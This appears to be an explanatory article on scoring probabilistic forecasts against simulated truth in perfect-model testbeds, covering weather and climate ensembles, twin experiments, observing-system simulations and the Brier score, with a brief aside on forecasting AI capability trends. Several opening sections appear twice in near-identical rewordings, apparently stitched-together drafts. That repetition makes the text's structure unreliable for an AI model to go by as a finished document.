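# Scoring probabilistic forecasts against simulated truth, from ensemble prediction to AI capability trends

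## What it means to score a forecast against a simulated truth

In a perfect-model testbed, researchers run a computer model, treat its output as what really happened, and score forecasts against it. Meteorologists began working this way in the 1960s to find out how far ahead it is possible to predict the weather, and climate scientists later adopted the method for forecasts that span years or decades. The model is called perfect because the experiment treats its output as the truth, not because it describes the Earth perfectly.

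This effort is needed because probabilistic forecasts, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain in Oslo on Thursday. Neither rain nor a dry day would show whether 30 percent was right, since both outcomes are also compatible with 20 or 45 percent. With a temperature forecast, somebody can read the thermometer on Thursday and find the error. In a talk on ensemble methods, the meteorologist Talagrand made the general point that the probability being estimated is no better known after the event than before it.

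Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability*, express the same difficulty in symbols. For a given time, *f* is the probability distribution that the forecaster issues, and *g* is the distribution that the true state comes from. The forecasts have "complete calibration" if *f* = *g* every time. Nobody can test this on real weather, because we observe only one draw from each day's *g*, and the next day has a different *g*.

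The 30 percent usually comes from an ensemble. Instruments never measure the atmosphere exactly, so a forecasting centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurements. *An Ensemble Forecasting Primer* (Sivillo, Ahlquist and Toth, 1997) defines an ensemble as a collection of forecasts that all verify at the same time. Each forecast is called a member. If three out of ten members predict rain in Oslo on Thursday, the centre can announce a 30 percent chance of rain.

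One day's weather can't show whether a probability forecast was good, so forecasters take all the days on which the forecast said 30 percent and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 30 percent of those days, and the 10 percent and 80 percent forecasts pass the same check, the forecasts have calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability. A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. If it rains in Oslo on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning will be perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, may also be calibrated, but her forecasts have more sharpness, meaning that her probabilities are closer to 0 or 100 percent. For an ensemble, sharpness means that the members lie close together. Dirkson and Buehner cite the widely used goal of making forecasts as sharp as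 possible while keeping them calibrated.

Pooling takes a lot of data. If the true chance of rain is 30 percent on each of 100 independent days, the observed share of rainy days will fall between about 21 and 39 percent nineteen times out of twenty. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either side takes roughly 8,000 days. A daily weather service may eventually collect that many, but a seasonal forecaster cannot. *Designing Multi model applications* (2020), a manuscript on merging several models into one probability forecast, puts the typical seasonal archive at fewer than 26 entries. Even with 26 entries, all of them 30 percent forecasts, rain in 12 percent or 48 percent of cases would not be very surprising.

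Errors in individual forecasts can also cancel out in the pooled count, however much data there is. If the true chance was 10 percent on half of the days and 50 percent on the other half, and the forecaster always said 30 percent, the pooled count would come out right even though every forecast was off by 20 percentage points.

### Generator, forecaster and score

A testbed has three parts. The generator is the model or procedure that produces the simulated truth. The forecaster, which may be a person, a statistical method or another model, is given limited information about that truth, such as a blurred version of the starting state or the record up to some date, and issues probabilities for the rest. The score turns the probabilities and the outcome into a number. It should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

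In the Oslo example, the experimenter runs a weather model for a simulated year and saves the result. She picks a Monday, takes readings of the model's state that day with errors as large as those of real instruments, and starts ten new runs from states that fit the readings. She finds rain on Thursday in three of the ten, then checks whether it rained that Thursday in the saved run. So far she has only imitated an ordinary forecast.

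But she can also return to the same Monday and start a thousand more runs from states that fit the blurred readings equally well. If 410 of them bring rain, the probability was about 41 percent, and the forecast of 30 percent was 11 points too low on that one day. A forecast based on only ten members could easily miss by that much by chance. When the simulated truth comes from a formula with random noise added, she doesn't need the thousand runs, because she chose the noise herself and can calculate the probability exactly.

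Simulation also makes tests easy to repeat, because they are limited by computing time rather than the calendar. A forecast for twenty years ahead can be scored as soon as the run finishes, and experimenters can get more rare events by simulating more years. If a flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, a real record of 100 years has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such flood, while 10,000 simulated years will contain about a hundred. *Demo of Perfect Model Predictability Functions*, part of the documentation for the Python climate prediction library climpred, lists a short observational record as the first reason for using the framework. The second is that a model's normal climate usually differs from the observed one, and a comparison within the model avoids that mismatch.

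That second convenience is also a drawback. Real-world forecasters have to cope with differences between the model and the Earth, and a testbed built this way has none of those differences.

### The early experiments

*A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (Lorenz, 1965) lists three possible reasons why weather forecasts fail: the atmosphere may not be deterministic, the observations may be incomplete or inaccurate, or the forecasting procedure may not behave as the atmosphere does. Real forecast errors mix all three, and nobody can separate them by looking at the weather. To isolate the contribution of the observations, Lorenz used a deterministic model, which ruled out the first reason, and produced both the "true" weather and the forecast from the same equations, which ruled out the third. Any remaining error had to come from the starting state.

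His model reduced the atmosphere to 28 numbers. After an initial run to let it settle, he computed 64 days of simulated weather. At every second day, he changed each of the 28 numbers slightly, one at a time, and ran the model forward for two days. From these nearly 900 short runs he worked out how fast a small random error grows. The growth depended heavily on the day, which an average over a handful of starting days would have missed. Over one eight-day stretch errors grew less than threefold, and over another more than fortyfold. If a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown by a factor of five, then the model's weather was sometimes predictable for two weeks and sometimes for only three days.

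Lorenz noted that the model's temperature contrast between equator and pole was about twice the realistic value, which speeds everything up, and that correcting for it would extend the forecast limits to between a week and a month. But the model also left out small-scale weather, and including it ought to make forecasts fail sooner. He wanted the study repeated with much better models before anyone drew similar conclusions about the real atmosphere.

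Others repeated it. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a first-hand account, describes a run at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado that began with one small change in temperature. After three or four weeks, the storms in both hemispheres were entirely different from those in the unperturbed run. The error stopped growing after about three weeks.

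These experiments compared pairs of runs, and a pair gives an error but no probability. *Stochastic dynamic prediction (1969)* obtained probabilities by keeping the laws deterministic, putting the uncertainty into the starting conditions, and following the whole distribution of possible states forward. The exact equation was too hard to solve in general, so the paper developed approximations. Leutbecher and Palmer, in a review of ensemble forecasting, count Thompson, Lorenz, Epstein and Leith as the pioneers of this period. They write that such a distribution carries useful information for as long as it differs from the climatological distribution, the one that past data would give without any forecast.

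*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) used 100 days of operational forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to compare error growth within a model with error growth against the real atmosphere. Two forecasts for the same day, made one day apart, amount to two runs of the same model from slightly different starts, so the gap between them shows how fast error grows when the model is the truth. The gap between a forecast and the centre's later estimate of the actual weather shows how fast error grows against the atmosphere. At the same size of error, growth against the atmosphere was roughly twice as fast. Growth within the model corresponds to potential predictability, how well a model predicts its own runs, and growth against the atmosphere to actual predictability, how well it predicts the real system.

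Lorenz read the gap mainly as room for improvement, and estimated that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. He also gave a gloomier reading, that the estimated limit of predictability had tended to shorten as models grew more realistic. The time small errors took to double had been about four days in his 28-variable model, five days in a 1966 assessment of larger models and three days in a 1969 model with moisture, and was now about 2.4 days. This seems to me the most instructive finding in the early literature, because it means that the limit measured in a testbed depends partly on the generator used to simulate the truth.

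## What it means to score a forecast against a simulated truth

In a perfect-model testbed, researchers run a computer model, treat that run as what really happened, and score forecasts against it. Meteorologists began working this way in the 1960s to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather, and climate scientists later adopted the method for forecasts that span years or decades. The model is called perfect because the experiment treats its output as the truth, though nobody claims that it describes the Earth perfectly.

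A simulated truth helps because probabilistic forecasts, which attach a probability to each possible outcome instead of naming one, are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster announces on Monday a 30 percent chance of rain in Oslo on Thursday. Whether or not it rains, the outcome doesn't show that 30 percent was right or wrong, because 20 or 45 percent would have been just as compatible with it. With a temperature forecast, by contrast, somebody can read the thermometer on Thursday and know the error. In a talk on ensemble methods, the meteorologist Talagrand made the general point that a probabilistic forecast estimates a probability, which nobody knows any better after the event than before.

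Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability*, express the same difficulty in symbols. Here *f* is the probability distribution that the forecaster issues for a given time, and *g* is the distribution that the true state comes from. The forecasts have "complete calibration" if *f* = *g* every time. Nobody can test this on real weather, because we observe only one draw from each day's *g*, and the next day has a different *g*.

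The 30 percent usually comes from an ensemble. Instruments never measure the atmosphere exactly, so a forecasting centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the measurements. *An Ensemble Forecasting Primer* (Sivillo, Ahlquist and Toth, 1997) defines an ensemble as a collection of forecasts that all verify at the same time. Each forecast is called a member. If three of ten members predict rain in Oslo on Thursday, the centre can announce a 30 percent chance of rain.

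One day's weather can't show whether a forecast's probabilities are right, so forecasters pool many days. They gather all the days on which the forecast said 30 percent and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 30 percent of those days, and the 10 percent and 80 percent forecasts pass the same check, the forecasts have calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains in Oslo on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning will be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Suppose a second forecaster says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and is also calibrated. Her forecasts have more sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are closer to 0 or 100 percent. For an ensemble, sharpness means that the members lie close together. Dirkson and Buehner cite an influential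 statement of the goal, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Pooling takes a lot of data. If the true chance of rain is 30 percent on each of 100 independent days, the observed share of rainy days will fall between about 21 and 39 percent nineteen times out of twenty. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either side takes roughly 8,000 days. A daily weather service might eventually collect that many cases, but a seasonal forecaster cannot. *Designing Multi model applications* (2020), a manuscript on merging several models into one probability forecast, notes that the archive in seasonal forecasting often holds fewer than 26 entries. Even if all 26 were 30 percent forecasts, rain in as few as 12 percent or as many as 48 percent of the cases would not be very surprising.

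Even with more data, a pooled count can hide errors in individual forecasts. If the true chance were 10 percent on half of the days and 50 percent on the other half, a forecaster who always said 30 percent would match the pooled count, although every forecast would be 20 percentage points off.

### Generator, forecaster and score

A testbed has three parts. The generator is the model or procedure that produces the simulated truth. The forecaster, which may be a person, a statistical method or another model, is given limited information about that truth (such as a blurred version of the starting state, or the record up to some date) and issues probabilities for the rest. The score turns the probabilities and the outcome into a number. It should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting probabilities other than its own best estimates.

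The experiment begins by imitating an ordinary forecast for Oslo. The experimenter runs a weather model for a simulated year and saves the result. She picks a Monday, takes readings of the model's state on that day, and adds errors as large as those real instruments make. She then starts ten new runs from states that fit these readings. Three of them have rain on Thursday, and she checks the saved run to see whether it rained there too.

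But she can also return to the same Monday and start a thousand more runs from states equally consistent with the blurred readings. If 410 of them bring rain, the probability was about 41 percent, and the forecast of 30 percent was 11 points too low that day. An ensemble of only ten members can easily miss by that much by chance. When the simulated truth comes from a formula with random noise added, she doesn't need the extra runs, because she chose the noise distribution and can calculate the probability from the formula.

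Simulations can be repeated as often as computing time allows, and a forecast for twenty years ahead can be scored as soon as the run finishes. More simulated years also contain more rare events. If a flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, a real record of 100 years has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such flood, while 10,000 simulated years will contain about a hundred. *Demo of Perfect Model Predictability Functions*, from the documentation of the Python climate prediction library climpred, gives the short observational record as its first reason for using the framework. Its second reason is that a model's normal climate can differ from the observed one, and comparing the model only with itself avoids that mismatch.

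That second convenience is also the drawback, because a testbed of this kind removes the differences between the model and the Earth that a real-world forecaster has to cope with.

### The early experiments

Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, listed three possible reasons why weather forecasts fail: the atmosphere may not be deterministic, the observations may be incomplete or inaccurate, or the forecasting procedure may not behave as the atmosphere does. Real forecast errors mix all three. To isolate the effect of the observations, Lorenz used a deterministic model, which ruled out the first reason, and produced both the "true" weather and the forecast from the same equations, which ruled out the third. Any remaining error had to come from the starting state.

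His model reduced the atmosphere to 28 numbers. After letting the model settle, he simulated 64 days of weather. At every second day, he changed each of the 28 numbers slightly, one at a time, and ran the model forward for two days. He used these nearly 900 short runs to calculate how fast a small random error grows. The growth rate depended heavily on the day. Errors grew less than threefold over one eight-day stretch and more than fortyfold over another. If a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown by a factor of five, then the model's weather was sometimes predictable for two weeks and sometimes for only three days.

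Lorenz wanted to see the study repeated with much better models before anyone drew similar conclusions about the real atmosphere. The model's temperature contrast between equator and pole was about twice the realistic value, which sped up its weather, and he thought that correcting this might extend the forecast limits to between a week and a month. But the model also had no small-scale weather, which ought to spoil forecasts sooner.

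A first-hand account, *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, describes one such run at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which began with a small change in temperature. After three or four weeks, the storms in both hemispheres were entirely different from those in the unperturbed run, and the error seemed to peak at about three weeks.

These experiments compared pairs of runs, which gives an error but no probability. *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic, put the uncertainty into the starting conditions, and followed the whole distribution of possible states forward. The exact equation was too hard to solve in general, so the paper developed approximations. In a review of ensemble forecasting, Leutbecher and Palmer count Thompson, Lorenz, Epstein and Leith as the pioneers of this period. They also explain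 that such a distribution carries useful information for as long as it differs from the climatological distribution, which is what past data would give without any forecast.

*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) compared the simulated limit of prediction with the real one, using 100 days of operational forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Two forecasts for the same day, made one day apart, amount to two runs of the same model from slightly different starts. The growth of the gap between them shows how fast error grows when the model is treated as the truth. This measures potential predictability, or how well a model predicts its own runs. The growth of the gap between a forecast and the centre's analysis of the actual weather measures actual predictability, or how well the model predicts the real system. For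 errors of the same size, growth against the atmosphere was roughly twice as fast.

Lorenz read the difference mainly as room for improvement, and estimated that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. He also gave a gloomier reading, that the estimated limit of predictability had tended to shorten as models grew more realistic. Small errors had taken about four days to double in his 28-variable model, five days in a 1966 assessment of larger models and three days in a 1969 model with moisture, and the estimate was now about 2.4 days. The limit measured in a testbed therefore depends partly on the generator, and a better generator may lower it.

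Murphy (1988), in *The impact of ensemble forecasts on predictability*, added ensembles to the design in the form that later work kept. He ran eight 50-day winter experiments with a UK Meteorological Office model. Each had seven ensemble members and one further run, made in exactly the same way, "to represent nature". The average of the seven members stayed usefully accurate for 50 percent longer than a single forecast when judged against that run. It was generally no better than a single forecast against the real weather, up to the normal limit of predictability, because the model had rather low skill. However, averaging did add skill in the four experiments where single forecasts kept some real skill past that limit.

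Climate scientists had a stronger reason to borrow the method. Atmospheric researchers called these studies "identical twin" experiments, and Bryan and Griffies (1996) used the same term for ocean studies in *North-Atlantic Climate Variability on Decadal Time-Scales*. The variations they studied each lasted 40 to 60 years in the model, so 150 years of measurements would cover about three. In *Predictability of North Atlantic Multidecadal Climate Variability*, Griffies and Bryan (1997) stated that they needed a model because the historical record could not establish how predictable the variations were.

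They started from a 1,000-year run of a coupled ocean and atmosphere model and branched off four ensembles of eight or twelve members, totaling 1,200 simulated years. Within an ensemble, every member began with the same ocean and a randomly chosen atmosphere. They measured how quickly the members drifted apart rather than scoring forecasts, and called the ocean predictable until the variance among members reached half of its long-run value. This works because in a perfect-model world the truth is one more member, so the distance between members is also the expected distance between forecast and truth. The main pattern in sea-surface height was predictable for 10 to 20 years when the model's overturning circulation was oscillating strongly, and for half that or less when it was not.

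In *A predictability study of simulated North Atlantic multidecadal variability*, the longer account of the same work, Griffies and Bryan (1997) conceded that both starting conditions were unrealistic. Assuming perfect knowledge of the ocean's state, which no one will ever have, overstates predictability. Drawing the atmosphere's state at random from the climate understates it, because real forecasters know more than that about today's atmosphere.

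### Two questions

In Murphy's experiments, the same ensemble method produced a large gain against simulated nature but almost none, on average, against real nature. The simulated result was correct, and it indicated what a better model might deliver. But a good result in such a testbed does not by itself establish that the method will do as well in reality.

The other question is whether the method can serve forecasts of AI capabilities, such as how long a task an AI system will be able to complete unaided two years from now. Leading models appear a few at a time, and each adds perhaps one point to a trend line, so a forecaster of AI progress has a record closer in size to the seasonal archive's 26 entries than to the daily weather service's. A forecast about 2030 can't be checked until 2030, long after the decisions that depended on it. Nobody can rerun the 2020s with less investment, or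 without some particular discovery, to see how often the trend changes. With simulated data, an analyst could draw ten thousand histories, cut each one off at "today", give them to a forecasting method, and count how often its 90 percent intervals contain what came next.

Building the generator is the hard part. A weather model uses equations of motion that physicists have tested in many other settings, so there is some reason to think even a crude model resembles the atmosphere. AI progress has no such equations. Whoever builds the generator has to decide how capabilities grow, how noisy the growth is, and whether it can suddenly speed up or stall, and forecasters disagree about all of these.

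## How a model run is made to stand in for reality

Climate scientists, unlike forecasters of AI progress, already have models they trust to some degree for generating simulated truth. They still have to decide how much of that truth the forecaster may see and how closely the forecaster's model may resemble the one that generated it. Both choices affect how good the forecasts look.

### Holding out a member

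The worked demonstration in climpred's documentation follows the usual procedure. It starts from a control run, a long simulation (here 300 years) that receives no real measurements. The control run shows the model's normal climate and supplies the starting states. The experimenters chose 12 start years from it and ran ten ensemble members for 20 years from each, a total of 2,400 simulated years.

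Perfect-model experiments need several start years because predictability depends on the starting state, as Lorenz found with his 28-variable model. The start years should also be far apart. Two of the twelve in the demonstration are only three years apart, so their 20-year forecasts overlap for 17 years and hardly count as separate tests. UCAR's *CESM2 Perfect Model Prediction Ensembles, 2030*, a set of runs with an American climate model, instead takes its starting states from five separate simulations of the year 2030. Each state has 15 members, which differ only by a tiny change in initial atmospheric temperature. With six start months, that makes 450 runs of two years each.

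Once the ten members from one start year have run, the experimenter sets one aside as the truth and gives the forecaster the other nine. Suppose the question is whether the North Atlantic will be warmer than normal in the fifth year. If six of the nine are warm that year, the forecast is 67 percent, and the experimenter scores it against the member she set aside. She repeats this with each member as the truth in turn, always giving the forecaster the other nine. She then does the same for the other start years and averages all the scores for year five. Repeating the process for every year from 1 to 20 gives a curve that shows how skill declines with lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the date it describes.

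The ensemble average must exclude the held-out member. Otherwise, the answer would make up a tenth of the forecast, and the mean-square error would be 19 percent too low.

Rotation relies on exchangeability, which means that the truth and the members can swap places without changing their joint distribution. A control run may not quite satisfy this if the experimenters create the other members by adding random changes to its starting state, because the control then begins in the middle of the group. Two members differ from each other by two random changes but from the control by only one, so at first they are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the control. The discrepancy disappears once the runs have drifted far apart. Murphy avoided it by making all eight runs of each experiment the same way.

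### Four ways to compare the same runs

climpred's *Comparisons*, the page of the documentation on this choice, offers four ways to pair forecasts with truths. The table applies them to the demonstration's 12 start years and ten members, with one of the ten acting as the control. The last column gives the average squared difference between forecast and truth at long lead times, when no trace of the shared start remains, as a multiple of the model's normal variance σ².

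| Comparison | Forecast | Truth | Pairs at each lead time | Long-run squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m2m | each other member | every member in turn | 1,080 | 2σ² |
| m2e | average of the other nine | every member in turn | 120 | 1.11σ² |
| m2c | each other member | the control | 108 | 2σ² |
| e2c | average of the other nine | the control | 12 | 1.11σ² |

The 2 in the last column follows from a standard identity, which Hacker and Baumhefner apply to weather maps in *Flow-Dependent Calibration of Ensemble Spread Using Forecast Spectra*. The variance of the difference between two runs equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Two runs from nearly the same start have a large covariance, so their difference is small. Once the runs are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The average of nine unrelated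 members has a variance of only σ²/9, so its expected squared difference from the truth is σ² + σ²/9.

Averaging raises the correlation at shorter lead times too. Suppose that, in year five, any two members from the same start have a correlation of 0.5. The average of nine members will have a correlation of about 0.67 with the tenth, because averaging cancels much of the variation that the members don't share. Two studies could therefore report 0.5 and 0.67 for the same ocean in the same runs. Anyone comparing published skill values has to check which comparison produced them.

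climpred puts distance-based scores on a common scale by dividing them by 2 when the forecast is a single member and by 1 when it is an ensemble average. A forecast with no skill left then scores about 1 either way. With ten members the match is not exact, because the ensemble-average score still includes the extra ninth.

The 1,080 pairs under m2m all come from the same 120 runs, and each run appears in 18 of them, so they carry much less information than 1,080 independent forecasts would. Under e2c there are only 12 pairs, so a single odd start year can change the result.

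Only m2m and m2c work with probabilistic scores, because an ensemble average is a single number with no distribution to score. Whichever the experimenter picks, she should also apply it to a simple reference forecast. The demonstration uses persistence, which assumes that present conditions continue, and climatology. It also uses the control run to generate an "uninitialized" ensemble, whose members do not share the truth's starting state. The predictability horizon is the last year in which the initialized ensemble scores better than the uninitialized one.

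### Twins and strangers

The experiments described so far are identical twin experiments, in which one model produces both the truth and the forecast. *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) uses the term even if the two runs differ in outside conditions, such as the wind over an ocean. A fraternal twin experiment uses two clearly different versions of one model, for example with different resolutions. In a nonidentical twin experiment, the truth comes from a different model altogether.

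The equations that Lorenz published in 1963, a drastically simplified description of convection, are small enough to show what each design leaves out. They describe how three numbers change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

The usual value of *r* is 28. Small errors then double about every 0.77 time units on average, roughly the time the solution takes to complete one loop.

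In an identical-twin experiment, the experimenter uses these equations for both the simulated truth and the forecast, and starts the forecast with an error of 0.01. At the average growth rate, the error will reach 1 after about five time units. Like Lorenz's 28-variable experiment, this design removes all error from the forecaster's model. An analyst makes the same simplification when generating artificial data from a straight line plus noise and then testing a method that fits straight lines.

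For a fraternal twin, she could leave *r* at 28 in the truth and set it to 27 in the forecaster's copy, which introduces one model error and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the forecaster knows the starting state exactly, so both runs begin at *x* = 10, *y* = 10 and *z* = 25. In the truth, *y* rises at a rate of 10 × (28 − 25) − 10 = 20. In the forecast, it rises at a rate of 10. After a hundredth of a time unit, the two values of *y* are about 0.1 apart, ten times the starting error in the identical twin.

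The forecaster could remove that error by tuning *r*. If the true system had a fourth variable that acted on the other three, no value of *r* would make the forecaster's equations right. This would be a structural error. To include such errors in a realistic testbed, experimenters usually take the truth from a model with a different design from the forecaster's.

Hacker and Baumhefner went through both stages with real weather models, starting with a fraternal pair. The truth came from ensembles of WRF, a regional weather model, and the forecasts came from a copy with added damping, an artificial smoothing that weakens small-scale weather. The damped ensembles spread too slowly, which would have made forecasts look too certain. Hacker and Baumhefner compared one damped forecast with one undamped forecast, measured how much variation was missing at each spatial scale, and increased the ensemble's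 spread accordingly. Averaged over six winter cases, the corrected spread closely followed that of the undamped model for four and a half days.

The experimenters then added a third model, the global climate model CCM3, whose numerical methods and treatment of physical processes differ from WRF's. With WRF as the truth and CCM3 as the forecast model, the correction enlarged the spread too much. With CCM3 as the truth and the damped WRF as the forecast model, it had almost no effect. The correction could repair the one fault that the experimenters had introduced, but CCM3 differed in other ways as well. If they had tested only the fraternal pair, the correction would have looked far more general than it is.

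Yu and colleagues compared the two extremes in the Gulf of Mexico to learn how much a forecasting system gains from data assimilation, the correction of a running model with new observations. Their forecast model was the regional ocean model ROMS. In the nonidentical twin, the truth came from a different ocean model, HYCOM, and in the identical twin it came from another ROMS run that started from a different state and used different boundary conditions and winds. They gave the forecast model simulated measurements of sea level and surface temperature, and compared its errors with those of a run that received no data.

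| Reduction in average error from surface data | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Currents | 46% | 25% |

In the identical twin experiment, the same model produced both the simulated truth and the forecast. Correcting the surface also corrected much of the deep water, because the forecast model linked the two exactly as the truth did. This made measurements below the surface look much less useful than in the nonidentical twin, where adding temperature and salinity profiles down to 1,000 metres across the central Gulf raised the reduction in salinity error from 11 to 23 percent. An agency that relied on the identical twin might buy too few of the instruments that take such profiles.

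A fraternal twin can avoid some of this if the two versions differ enough. *Development and Calibration of a Rigorous Fraternal Twin Ocean OSSE System* (Halliwell, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2012) described such a pair for the same Gulf, made from two substantially different configurations of HYCOM that imitate different types of model. Halliwell's group later proposed checking that truth and forecast drift apart about as fast as good ocean models drift away from the real ocean. But Yu and colleagues found that both of their designs passed this check for sea level. The error grew by 0.040 centimetres a day in the identical twin and 0.048 in the nonidentical one, compared with 0.042 against satellite measurements. The identical twin came closer to the real rate and still gave the misleading result, so checking one quantity is not enough. Yu and colleagues recommended also comparing the benefit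 of assimilation in the testbed with its benefit when the system uses real observations.

### Letting each model be the truth in turn

The result of a nonidentical twin experiment depends on which model the experimenter picks as the truth. If she has a collection of climate models, she can treat each one as the truth in turn, just as she would hold out each ensemble member in turn. Researchers call this a model-as-truth or pseudo-reality test.

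In *A probability and decision-model analysis of a multi-model ensemble of climate change*, Räisänen and Palmer (2001) used 16 of 17 climate model experiments to make a forecast and treated the remaining one as reality. One event they forecast was that the 20-year period around the doubling of carbon dioxide would be at least 1°C warmer than the present at a given place. If 12 of the 16 models show that much warming, the forecast probability is 75 percent, and it is scored against whether the seventeenth model shows it too. Forecasts of temperature events were consistently more skilful than forecasts of precipitation events, such as a decrease of 10 percent or more.

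The UN climate panel's fourth assessment report, IPCC (2007), calls this a "perfect model approach", even though the models disagree with each other. It also points out that, in the same test, users who acted on the probabilities would have had lower hypothetical costs from climate events than users who acted on a single model's yes-or-no prediction.

This design captures the differences between the models, including structural ones, but not the errors that all of them share. If every model lacks the same process, so does every simulated truth, and no forecast scores worse for omitting it. All 17 experiments also used the same gradual rise in carbon dioxide, so the test excludes uncertainty about future emissions. Räisänen and Palmer therefore described their results as an upper estimate of forecast quality.

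The design can also test a method for improving an ensemble. In *Accounting for multi-model ensemble dependence and the Ensemble Dependence Transformation*, Bishop and Abramowitz start from "replicate Earths", imaginary perfect models that share our planet's climate but have their own random weather. Their transformation adjusts the average and spread of a real ensemble so that both relate to observations as they would in an ensemble of replicate Earths. To test it, they treated simulations of the 21st century as observations and checked whether the adjusted ensemble came closer to them than the original did.

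*Climate Model Dependence and the Ensemble Dependence Transformation of CMIP Projections* (2015) reports that the adjustment reduced the mean-square difference between the ensemble average and the simulated observations by an average of 30 percent. It also made the ensemble's spread match the actual errors much better, and changed projected global warming by as much as 16 percent.

The same paper points out that climate models share treatments of physical processes and sometimes even code, which is a problem for the test as well as for the projections. If the collection holds two near-copies of one model, then whenever one serves as the truth, the other is nearly identical to it. A method that learns to favour models resembling the truth will give the other a large weight and score very well. No climate model resembles the Earth that closely, so experimenters should remove near-copies before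 they begin.

### Synthetic observations

The designs differ in what the forecaster's model gets wrong, but the forecaster also needs a starting state. In the demonstration and the UCAR runs, this is a slightly altered copy of the simulated world's complete state. The forecaster therefore knows the temperature and wind at every point, even in the middle of the ocean and the upper atmosphere, with only tiny errors. Real forecasters have only scattered and imperfect measurements.

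Meteorologists imitate that handicap in observing system simulation experiments, mostly to judge a new satellite or instrument before anyone builds it. The procedure in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, a draft textbook chapter, begins with a "nature run", a long simulation that serves as the truth. The experimenters calculate what each instrument would have measured in that simulated world, add realistic errors, and feed the results into a forecasting system. They do this once with today's instruments and once with the proposed instrument added, then compare both sets of forecasts with the nature run. Yu and colleagues followed the same steps in the Gulf. They sampled sea level and surface temperature once a week at every fifth grid point, and added random errors with standard deviations of 2 centimetres and 0.3°C.

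Schlatter (2006), in *Using a Nature Run as Truth Versus*, argued against using as the nature run the analyses of the real atmosphere that forecasting centres produce several times a day. A free-running simulation follows one possible course of the weather throughout, but each analysis pulls the model towards new measurements, so a series of them jumps between courses.

The Lorenz equations show how much the starting error can matter. With a starting error of 0.01, the forecast lasted about five time units before the error reached 1, and with 0.0001 it would last about ten. An experimenter who skips the synthetic observations and picks a small perturbation for convenience can therefore double the forecast's useful range without improving the forecasting method. A tiny perturbation is justified in a study of only the upper limit of predictability, as long as readers take the result as a limit.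 Similarly, in simulated histories of AI progress, a forecaster should see noisy benchmark results from a limited number of models, not the smooth underlying trend that the generator produced.

Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, measured the effect in a full weather forecasting system. Their main nature run was a 13-month simulation with the European centre's model, and they made the forecasts with GEOS-5, a NASA model. They took synthetic readings at the times and places where real instruments had reported in the summer of 2005. They added instrument errors to the readings and adjusted the size of these errors until the readings corrected the forecasting system about as strongly as real ones do. For comparison, they ran an identical twin experiment, in which GEOS-5 also produced the nature run. They repeated both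 experiments without the added instrument errors, so the readings were nearly exact but still had the usual gaps.

In the identical twin, leaving out the instrument errors gained about 12 hours of lead time, so a forecast for three and a half days ahead was as good as a three-day forecast had been. The gain lasted through the whole five-day forecast. With the European model as the truth, the gain almost disappeared after the first day, because the differences between the two models dominated the error. Adding instrument errors therefore matters most when the same model produces both the truth and the forecast and model differences add no error. A forecaster who receives the complete state also avoids the gaps between instruments, an advantage the 12 hours does not include.

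A further experiment nearly removed those gaps. Privé and Errico kept the European model as the truth but supplied the forecast model with error-free weather-balloon readings from every other grid point of the nature run, up to a great height. Compared with the realistic network, forecasts gained about a day of lead time outside the tropics and two to three days within them. But the errors, tiny at first, grew very fast for the first 24 to 36 hours. This early growth didn't appear when they used the same dense network with the identical twin's nature run, so its main cause must have been the difference between the two models.

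The twin experiment has two limitations. It used the instruments of 2011, although leaving out two of the newer data sources made little difference. Privé and Errico also had to reuse the error settings from the main experiment, because no real forecasting system has a perfect model to calibrate the twin against.

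## Scores when the true probabilities are known

An experimenter can score forecasts of simulated outcomes with the same scores that forecasters use on real weather, chiefly the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). She also knows the true probabilities, so she can calculate what a perfect forecast would have scored and work out how much of a bad score came from the forecast and how much from bad luck.

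### The Brier score

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A 40 percent forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry. If the true probability of rain is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

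The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*. She therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, or her best estimate of it, which makes the score proper.

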